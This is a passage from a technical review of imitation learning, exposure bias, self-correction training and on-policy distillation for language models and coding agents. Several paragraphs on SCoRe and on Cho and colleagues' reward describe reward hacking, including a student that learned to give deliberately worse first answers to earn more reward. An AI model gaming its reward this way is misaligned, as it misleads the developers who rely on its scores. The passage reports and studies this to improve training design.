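*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that cloning is less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. The bound depends on how mistakes are spread over trajectories. An error rate of 0.001 over 50 steps could mean that 5% of trajectories contain one mistake each, or that 0.1% of trajectories are wrong at every step. If a single mistake can ruin a whole trajectory, the loss is up to $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ in the first case but at most $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$ in the second.

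Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that a trajectory contains any disagreement at all. They assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation and that the student could in principle copy it exactly. With the usual SFT loss and $n$ teacher trajectories, the student's expected reward then falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

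with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could learn. The length of the task appears only through these two quantities. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger when errors are recoverable.

The result also holds only if $|\Pi|$ does not grow with the length of the task. This is generally true when the student uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If the student has a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can remove it. For shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the teacher can improve on cloning's linear growth in every problem, even when mistakes are easy to repair.

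In tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, cloned students did no worse at 500 steps than at 50. Each student had the same network architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's behaviour. Results were less clear on a language task, in which a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order. Errors increased with sequence length, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex teacher. The size of the teacher's weights also grew with length, which is consistent with that explanation.

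The assumptions often fail for language models. Developers usually train a small student to imitate a much larger teacher. If the student can't copy the teacher exactly, the extra factor of $T$ can reappear, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Language models also sample their outputs at random, and with a random teacher the number of trajectories needed can grow with $T^2$ even when errors are rare. Questioning the teacher interactively doesn't remove this growth in general.

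Foster and colleagues identify other ways interaction can help. In their example, a teacher's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but recovering from a wrong first action is simple. A cloned student has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can let the student get the first step wrong and teach it to recover. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but a small model learning from a large one may be in a similar position.

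### How far agents drift from their teachers

Software agents are a good test because they work in many short turns, reading files, running commands and editing code, and each turn becomes part of the context for the next. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, drifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher they had learned to imitate. Each model attempted ten tasks 50 times. The researchers used an embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a vector, then compared the students' vectors with the teacher's.

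The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. The teacher's own attempts stayed close to one another, so the growth was not just random variation between attempts. However, the measure doesn't separate mistakes from harmless differences in approach, such as when two agents read different files but find the same bug.

Li and colleagues compared token probabilities instead, in contexts that the student had reached. As SFT progressed, the divergence between a 4-billion-parameter student and its teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on the teacher's trajectories raised it to 0.126. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. This measurement is closer to the theory, because $\varepsilon'$ stands for the student's disagreement with the teacher in the student's own situations.

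### Letting the teacher take over

DAgger in its original form is awkward for software agents because the teacher supplies single steps, while the only reliable check is whether the finished repair passes its tests. Lauffer and colleagues therefore let the student begin each task and hand over to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher receives the student's whole history, with no indication that another model produced it, and works until the end. The researchers keep the trajectory only if the repair passes the tests, and train the student only on the teacher's part.

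In one example, the student spends 29 turns rereading the same three files without finding the bug. The teacher takes over, finds the bug, writes a script that reproduces it, and fixes it. A trajectory by the teacher alone probably wouldn't show how to get out of such a loop.

The 32-billion-parameter student had already trained on 2,000 teacher trajectories. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, after further training on different data. The scores are for comparing training methods. The models in these experiments are small, and the strongest current systems score much higher.

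| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 teacher trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 teacher trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 teacher trajectories | 40.0% |

The smaller mixture did better than the 3,000 teacher trajectories while using about two-thirds as much data. The larger mixture is almost the same size as the teacher-only set and resolved 20 more issues. Gaps this small need some caution. Another 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% in its developers' evaluation but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it. Differences in the test set-up alone can therefore change a score by about four points, although all the rows in the table share one set-up.

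The handovers also suggest that many of the student's mistakes could be repaired, though perhaps not all. On training tasks that the teacher had solved before, 62.3% of attempts passed when the teacher took over, compared with 36% when the student worked alone.

If corrections help because they cover situations the student gets itself into, later handovers should be more useful, since they give the student more time to drift. Lauffer and colleagues trained on three equal sets of corrected trajectories, each mixed with the same number of teacher trajectories. The student scored 31% when the handovers came in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% when they came in turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% when they came in turns 16 to 30. The scores rise in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight issues.

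### Mixing turns

Li and colleagues stayed closer to DAgger. At each turn, they randomly selected either the student's or the teacher's action to execute, and the teacher supplied the training label either way. The teacher took every turn in the first round, and on average 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three, so the student controlled a minority of turns even at the end.

They also tested an AggreVaTe-style version, in which the student begins and the teacher finishes. It uses AggreVaTe's handover but not its costs, so all the teacher's actions count equally. Both versions used a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

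The next table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter student on 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GRPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The last column is the number of issues resolved divided by the number of repairs submitted.

| Training | Issues resolved | Repairs submitted | Share of submitted repairs that worked |
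|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 53.4% | 21.7% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 97.6% | 23.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 98.5% | 23.8% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 97.2% | 25.2% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 97.9% | 27.9% |

The low GRPO score is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO trained on 293 tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. A student that resolves about one issue in nine also produces few successes for a policy gradient to reinforce.

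SFT doubled the number of issues resolved, mostly because the student submitted more repairs. Before training, it submitted something for only half of the issues. Afterwards it nearly always did, but the share of submissions that worked rose by only two percentage points. The student seems to have learned a surface feature of the trajectories, which is how they should end. However, the untrained student may have submitted mainly on easy issues, in which case SFT improved its repairs more than the last column suggests. DAgger-style training led to about as many submissions as SFT, but more of them worked.

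SFT also had less data. Only 684 teacher trajectories passed the tests, whereas the DAgger-style student collected 512 trajectories in each of five rounds and kept any that ended in a valid submission. Li and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with equal numbers of training samples, on 100 issues from the benchmark. SFT reached 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger-style training reached 26%. DAgger-style training also did better with an 8-billion-parameter student on the main test, scoring 29.8% compared with 23.4% for SFT.

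On-policy distillation, which gives the student full control from the start, scored 13% on the 100 issues with about 3,000 training samples, compared with 20% for both mixed methods. A weak student working alone often fails early, so much of the teacher's advice concerns situations that are already hard to recover from. DAgger avoids some of this by handing over control gradually.

### Training on the student's own steps

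A corrected trajectory contains turns by both the student and the teacher, and a developer has to decide which turns to train on. SFT on all of them gives the student's fruitless searching the same weight as the teacher's recovery. When Lauffer and colleagues repeated their best mixture but trained on the student's turns as well as the teacher's, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost the same as with no further training.

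The student's own trajectories were poor training data even when they passed the tests. The researchers also trained the student on trajectories it had produced entirely by itself, keeping only those that passed. This kind of filtering often helps in mathematics, but here it brought the 7-billion-parameter student little or no benefit and made the 32-billion-parameter student much worse.

Long trajectories may explain the difference. An agent can take up to 80 turns on one issue, and it can waste many of them and still end with a working repair. The tests check only the final repair, but SFT on a passing trajectory trains the student to imitate every step. Lauffer and colleagues removed trajectories in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These trajectories had all passed the tests and made up less than 4% of the data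 for the larger student, but leaving them in reduced the best score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

Imitating the student's turns was not always harmful. With the 7-billion-parameter student, training on corrected trajectories raised the score from 13.3% to 17% on a different set of issues, whether or not the training included the student's turns.

Whether a critic has checked the student's steps may matter more than who wrote them. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on trajectories that were mostly its own. The student attempted each problem, and a 72-billion-parameter teacher replaced only the earliest wrong step. The student then continued from the corrected step, and the teacher corrected any further mistakes in the same way. The researchers kept only the trajectories that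 ended in a correct answer.

After SFT on these trajectories, the student averaged 46.1 on eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual research, compared with 43.0 after cloning complete teacher trajectories, and it did better on all eight. Unlike the student's turns in the software experiments, the steps before each correction had passed a teacher's review. The tasks were also different from the software tasks and much shorter, so the review may not be the only reason that imitating those steps helped.

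Lyu and colleagues argue that correcting the earliest error makes losses grow linearly with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the student rarely makes errors in the situations it reaches on its own, which is what the training is supposed to achieve, and they describe the result as conditional. Confirming it would require comparing losses across task lengths, because a higher average score doesn't show how fast losses grow.

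The location of the error was also useful for scoring. In a further stage, Lyu and colleagues restarted the student just before its original mistake and trained it with GRPO. The student earned the full reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for reproducing the teacher's correction. Its average rose to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. When it started each problem from the beginning instead, it reached only 48.4.

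## Can a model trained on good text recover from its own errors?

A model can drift off course within a single answer, for much the same reason that an agent drifts over a long task. SFT trains it to continue correct prefixes, but when it writes by itself, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias and argued that errors would quickly accumulate. If they are right, a model needs training on its own mistakes, as well as on good text, to learn to recover from them.

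### Practice on imperfect prefixes

A few months earlier, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). For each token in the training text, the model sees the correct previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise sees a token it has predicted itself. The value of $\epsilon$ starts near 1 and falls during training, so the model gets more practice with its own output as that output improves.

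On image captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of up to four words a text shares with human-written references. The gradual schedule was essential, since a model that always saw its own tokens scored only 11.2. A control that used random words in place of the model's own predictions scored 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from training on noisier text. On a second task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences, the results did not show whether scheduled sampling had fixed the mismatch or only reduced overfitting.

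Scheduled sampling has a flaw that DAgger doesn't share. When the model's own words replace part of the prefix, the target stays the same. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that reads "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the original. DAgger would use a teacher's choice of next word instead, but in 2015 nobody had such a teacher for text. Ranzato and colleagues considered it generally intractable to compute the best next word after an arbitrary prefix. A large language model can now serve as the teacher, as in on-policy distillation.

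Their own method, MIXER, does not need a label for each word. Training starts with ordinary SFT on the references. The model then writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself, and REINFORCE trains it on those words using a score for the whole sentence. The part the model writes grows in stages until it covers the whole sentence. The gradual start matters here too, because REINFORCE never learned these tasks in a reasonable time from a random starting point. For summaries, the table below reports ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences they contain. For the other two tasks, it reports BLEU-4.

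| Task | Ordinary training | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER trains the model on prefixes it generated itself, and also trains it directly on the score used in the test. Further summarisation results help to separate these effects. A MIXER model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from ordinary training. A MIXER model trained on BLEU did beat ordinary training on ROUGE, by 15.1 to 13.01. Training on its own prefixes may therefore have helped, but much of the gain depended on which score the training rewarded.

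### Measuring the damage directly

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured exposure bias directly instead of measuring the gain from a remedy. They had a model continue either real Wikipedia text or text it had written. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do clearly better after real text, and the difference should widen as the prefix gets longer.

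One of their measures compares the model's next-word probabilities $P_M$ with the true ones, $P_D$, after a prefix of $l$ words:

$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix} \sim P_M}\big[d(P_M, P_D)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{prefix} \sim P_D}\big[d(P_M, P_D)\big]}$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two probability distributions. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts as well after its own text as after real text.

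A toy language shows how the ratio could be high. Suppose that half of all texts start with A and half with B, but the model starts with A 90% of the time. Its next prediction has an error of 0.4 after A and no error after B. The average error is then 0.2 after real openings and 0.36 after the model's own, which gives a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B has probably seen more texts that start with B, so it should also start with B more often.

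Nobody knows the true next-word probabilities of English, so the experiment used one language model as the source of real text and trained a smaller model on its output. The ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 words. Human raters gave similar results for a model trained on Wikipedia. They scored its writing quality about 1% higher after a real prefix than after a model-written one, and its consistency with the prefix about 3% higher. Flaws in the model-written prefixes probably account for some of the 3% difference.

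The model also recovered from prefixes much worse than the ones it writes itself. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered the continuation's BLEU score by roughly 6 to 9%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. The usual account of exposure bias predicts that the drop should grow.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the original claim was never well defined and that their measures are only proxies for it. A model that ignored the preceding words when choosing each word would easily pass their test, but its text would be useless. The measures also take the prefix as given, so a continuation that fits a false statement in the prefix counts as a success. Their results therefore show that a model can keep writing well after a mistake, but not that it will correct the mistake.

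### Committed to a wrong start

A translation that continues fluently from a wrong opening still fails, because the whole sentence has to match its source. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical documents and tested them on more medical text and on computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The German for "We found him" came out as "Do not pass it", and a verse about people who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines." Only 1 to 2% of medical translations were hallucinations, compared with 33 to 35% in the other subjects.

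To find out why, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a model that had begun the wrong sentence was likely to continue it. On medical text, the correct opening was so much more probable that the model rarely began a wrong one. The harm from the same weakness can therefore range from almost none to a great deal, depending on the dataset.

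Translation programs usually extend several partial translations at once. Hallucinations rose from 33% when the program kept 4 candidates to 39% when it kept 50. This fits the explanation above, because a wrong opening is more likely to survive when the program keeps more candidates.

Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, a form of reward-weighted learning. The model samples four translations of each sentence, and training shifts probability towards those with better BLEU scores. Hallucinations in the unfamiliar subjects fell from 33% to 26% in one model and from 35% to 29% in another. BLEU hardly changed on medical text, the familiar subject, so testing only on that would have shown little benefit. Like MIXER, this training rewards the quality of the whole sentence, so the improvement may not come entirely from reducing exposure bias.

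Researchers kept disputing the size of the effect, partly because these studies measured different things. Bengio and Ranzato and their colleagues measured gains from remedies that also changed something else. He and colleagues measured losses on familiar text that had no single right continuation. Wang and Sennrich used unfamiliar sentences that each had one meaning to preserve. The results suggest that small errors don't usually build up into bad writing, but a model can start with a mistake and keep building on it in well-written sentences.

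### The same error from the user or the model

A model that doesn't correct its own error may be unable to recognise it, or may recognise it but not act on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by giving a model the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the error, for example a statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui writes the same statement into the model's reply and lets the model continue. Only the label showing who wrote the statement changes. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

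Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A value of 1, or 100%, means the model never recovers from its own errors. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. On school mathematics problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 18% of the time when it was their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error raised the 18% success rate to about 80% without any training.

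The models' training data may explain this. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in datasets commonly used for SFT. The typical example in the ordinary datasets had none, because people who write example answers rarely leave their mistakes in. In two datasets produced by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median example had 30 and 170.

To test this, Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained errors and corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it had learned something more general than how to fix particular sums. The next table shows its accuracy before and after training.

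| Test | Model's error, before | Model's error, after | User's error, before | User's error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |

The model got much better at correcting its own errors, but the blind spot also shrank because the model got worse at correcting the user's. On school mathematics, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. It would have fallen only to 44% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%. Training on corrections therefore made the model much more likely to correct itself, but no better at recognising errors.

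Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's errors. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least that share when they first made them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case a habit of saying "Wait" would not help.

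Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's. Fine-tuning Llama on 600,000 traces from a reasoning model produced two models with a blind spot 84.1% smaller, so models can learn self-correction by imitation when the examples contain enough of it. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41.4%. The strongest current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the results for reasoning models are probably a better guide to them.

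### Few real edits

Correction training looks effective in Self-Correction Bench, but an earlier study found that a similar approach taught very little. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and then check its work, telling it that there might be an error but not whether there was one.

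The researchers built two kinds of correction data from the model's own output. One followed STaR and kept only the traces in which a wrong first answer became a right second answer. The other, called Pair-SFT, matched a wrong solution with a separately sampled right solution to the same problem. For each kind, they also trained a model with extra examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

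| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Before training, asking the model to check its work lowered its score by 11.2 points, because it spoiled far more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. After Pair-SFT, checking raised the score by 1.8 points. Nearly all the improvement between the two came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems the model repaired rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%, or about four more problems out of 500. With the right–right examples added, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The training therefore taught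 the model little about correcting errors, though three of the four versions gave slightly better first answers.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much each model changed its solution between attempts. They used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and divided it by the combined length of the two texts. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The fine-tuned models were much more conservative and often changed nothing, a pattern the researchers call "behaviour collapse".

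The other problem was distribution shift. As Pair-SFT training went on, the student got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's wrong answers, but worse at correcting the answers it was now producing.

In programming, Pair-SFT raised the student's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on a separate test where the student had to repair its own programs, its second attempt scored 1.8 points lower than its first, whereas the untrained model had gained 3.0 points. Testing only on another model's mistakes would have made the training look successful.

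### Rewarding the change

RL on the student's own attempts deals with distribution shift, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the student for a correct second answer, both answers improved, but the difference between them didn't grow. The student could earn the same reward without learning to correct itself, by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

SCoRe discourages that shortcut in two stages. In the first, the student earns a reward only for its second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. The student can't improve its first answers much, so it has to learn to change them on the second try.

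In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the total for each outcome, using an illustrative $\alpha = 2$.

| First and second answers | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
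| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus rewards correcting a wrong answer and penalizes spoiling a right one. It also allows reward hacking, because when $\alpha$ is above 1, a model gets a higher reward for a wrong answer followed by a correction than for two right answers. It could therefore increase its reward by getting first answers wrong and then correcting them. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where accuracy on first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. The KL penalties and the first stage probably help to prevent it.

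Second answers reached 64.4%, 4.4 points higher than first answers. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. When the researchers replaced RL in the second stage with SFT on filtered attempts, second answers reached only 58.4%, so practice on fresh mistakes also helped.

Even so, the evidence that SCoRe improved the repairs themselves is weaker on mathematics than these totals suggest. SCoRe repaired 5.8% of all problems, compared with 5.4% for Pair-SFT. It had fewer wrong answers to repair, but it still fixed only 14.5% of them, while Pair-SFT fixed about 11% of its own. The evidence is stronger on programming, where SCoRe repaired 15.2% of all problems, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model and 4.3% for Pair-SFT.

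SCoRe also needs a model that already makes real changes to its answers some of the time. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried SCoRe's first stage on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training collapsed. When this model's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. A penalty that kept the first answer from changing during training therefore kept the second from changing too. Training became stable after the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce second answers that differed from its first.

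Cho and colleagues then designed a different reward for small models. It gives partial credit for each test that a program passes and subtracts part of the first answer's score from the second's. When they subtracted all of it, the student often learned to give a worse first answer because that raised its reward, a kind of reward hacking that SCoRe's bonus also risks. With half subtracted, accuracy rose from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. A student fine-tuned on correction examples improved only from 44.2% to 44.4%.

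The student also has to be able to solve the problem. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to three models that reasoned poorly in Korean. Their accuracy on Korean mathematics problems rose by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. On samples of problems they had previously failed, the models genuinely corrected themselves in only 2 to 29% of cases. RL worked much better after fine-tuning had connected the Korean questions to reasoning abilities the models already had in English.

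### More attempts, no more success

A more recent experiment separated the number of corrections from their quality. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations at every token. One model, while explaining how to calculate probabilities, began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question.

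The largest model they tested, Llama-3.3-70B, restarted in this way in 7.4% of its responses, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. Smaller models rarely restarted. The researchers therefore tried to teach the behaviour to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples with an off-topic opening, an admission of the error and then a proper answer. They trained this model only on the text from the correction onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic.

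As the share of these examples in the training data rose from 10% to 90%, the student tried to correct itself more often, but the same fraction of attempts improved the answer. The student had learned when people typically write "Wait, that's not right" without getting better at the correction that should follow.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that they tried only one training recipe. The steering also stayed on during the second attempt, which may have limited how good any correction could be. When they gave the 70-billion-parameter model an off-topic opening and turned the steering off, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% with the steering on. Ordinary mistakes probably also differ in whether their cause persists. A slip in arithmetic may have no further effect once the student goes back to it, but a misunderstanding of the question will affect the second attempt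 as much as the first.

### Three separate skills

These results look contradictory only if self-correction is one skill. A student can get better at producing corrections, at correcting the right thing, or at avoiding errors in the first place, and each can improve without the others. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, and $h$ the chance that the student spoils a right answer when asked to check it. Let $q$ be the chance that it really changes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that the change makes the answer right. Its final accuracy is then

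$$a(1 - h) + (1 - a)\,q\,s$$

Avoiding errors raises $a$, and producing more corrections raises $q$. Correcting the right thing means a high $s$ and a low $h$.

Tsui's test sets $a$ to zero by writing the error into the answer. The models could fix many of these errors when a user made them, so $s$ could be high from the start. The main obstacle was a low $q$, which a few thousand examples of correction raised. The fine-tuning by McKenzie and colleagues also raised $q$ but left $s$ unchanged. Pair-SFT mainly reduced $h$, from about 30% to 7%, and hardly changed the product of $q$ and $s$.

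Kumar and colleagues also trained a student by RL on first answers only. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time, the highest rate among their students and slightly above SCoRe's. When the researchers asked it to check its work, accuracy fell to 59.4%, because it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

Counting a student model's corrections would not reveal whether it has learned only the surface form of correction, because a student that has seen many edited emails might write "On reflection, that sounds harsh" and soften a word or two even in a draft that was already polite. A better test would give the student an unlabeled mix of its own good and bad drafts and record what it changes and whether the result is better.

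## Does the difference come from the feedback or from whose samples are used?

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, students corrected themselves better after RL on fresh attempts than after SFT on a fixed set of corrections. Like most comparisons of SFT with RL, this one changes both the kind of feedback and the source of the text. SFT usually trains a student on text that the current student didn't write, while RL scores the current student's own text. If RL does better, either difference could be the reason.

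| | Someone else's text | The student's own text |
|---|---|---|
| **A teacher supplies text or token probabilities** | SFT on a teacher's answers, off-policy distillation | DAgger, on-policy distillation, self-distillation |
| **A critic supplies only scores** | DPO on another model's answers | Policy gradients, filtering of fresh samples |

An edited email falls between the columns because it keeps part of the student's draft. The usual comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both the feedback and the source of the text. An experiment has to compare cells within one column to measure the effect of the feedback, and within one row to measure the effect of the source.

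### A teacher's probabilities as rewards

On-policy distillation gives a student detailed feedback from a teacher without training it on the teacher's text. It works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer by itself.
2. The teacher writes nothing, but calculates the probability it would have given each token of that answer.
3. The developer subtracts the log of the student's probability from the log of the teacher's. The result is the token's reward.
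4. A policy gradient raises the probability of tokens with a positive reward and lowers that of the others.
5. The student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3. GRPO, by comparison, typically gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

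A token affects everything that comes after it, so an exact gradient would credit it with the later rewards too. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that current methods simplify this by counting only each token's own reward. A harmless-looking word that leads the student into a bad paragraph is therefore not penalized for that paragraph.

Yang and colleagues also show that on-policy distillation is a special case of KL-penalised RL. For any reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its objective equals

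$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

because the two reference terms cancel. The reward measures how far the teacher has moved from the reference, and it has the same weight as the penalty. Multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda$ changes the best policy to one proportional to $\pi_T^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$. Suppose the reference chooses equally between two phrasings and the teacher chooses the first 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the ideal student chooses it 94% of the time, which exaggerates the teacher's change. In tests on mathematics and programming, values above 1 improved on the standard method. One student that learned from several specialist teachers even outperformed all of them. However, the method exaggerates whatever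 distinguishes the teacher from the reference, including its bad habits.

### Two ways to measure disagreement

Standard on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, whereas SFT on a teacher's answers in effect minimises the forward KL divergence. For the next token $v$, these are

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

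Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it is large when the student often does something the teacher would almost never do. The table compares two students learning to open an email.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" | 49.5% | 98% | 35% |
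| "Thanks" | 49.5% | 1% | 35% |
| An insult | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Forward KL | | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Student B is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, because it uses both polite openings, but student A is closer by reverse KL, because it rarely insults anyone.

The choice also matters when several teachers disagree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that minimising the average forward KL gives an ordinary average of the teachers' distributions, while minimising the average reverse KL gives a normalised geometric average. Suppose an expert gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 97% and each wrong one 1%, while a second teacher gives each answer 25%. The ordinary average puts 61% on the correct answer and the geometric average puts 77% on it. But if the second teacher is misleading and gives the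 correct answer only 0.01%, the ordinary average still puts about 49% on it, while the geometric average puts only 5%. Reverse KL preserves an expert's confidence better when the other teacher is merely uncertain, but one badly mistaken teacher can do more damage.

Typical SFT and RL also differ in a third way, the direction of the divergence, but this doesn't have to depend on the source of the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a developer with access to the teacher's full next-token probabilities can use either direction on either model's text.

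### The student as its own teacher

On-policy distillation normally needs a separate, better model as the teacher. Self-distillation instead uses the student itself, given extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls its version SDPO and applies it mainly to programming. The student writes a program, and the test system returns an error message or a failed test. The same model then receives the problem, this feedback and, if another of its attempts passed, that correct program. It recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the extra information towards these new ones.

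In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The prompted model's predictions differ from the original model's mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The short comment thus provides a correction at a specific place in the code, although nobody marked that place or wrote a new program.

Their experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, fill three of the four cells in the table at the start of this section. The last column shows the average of four measures of other abilities.

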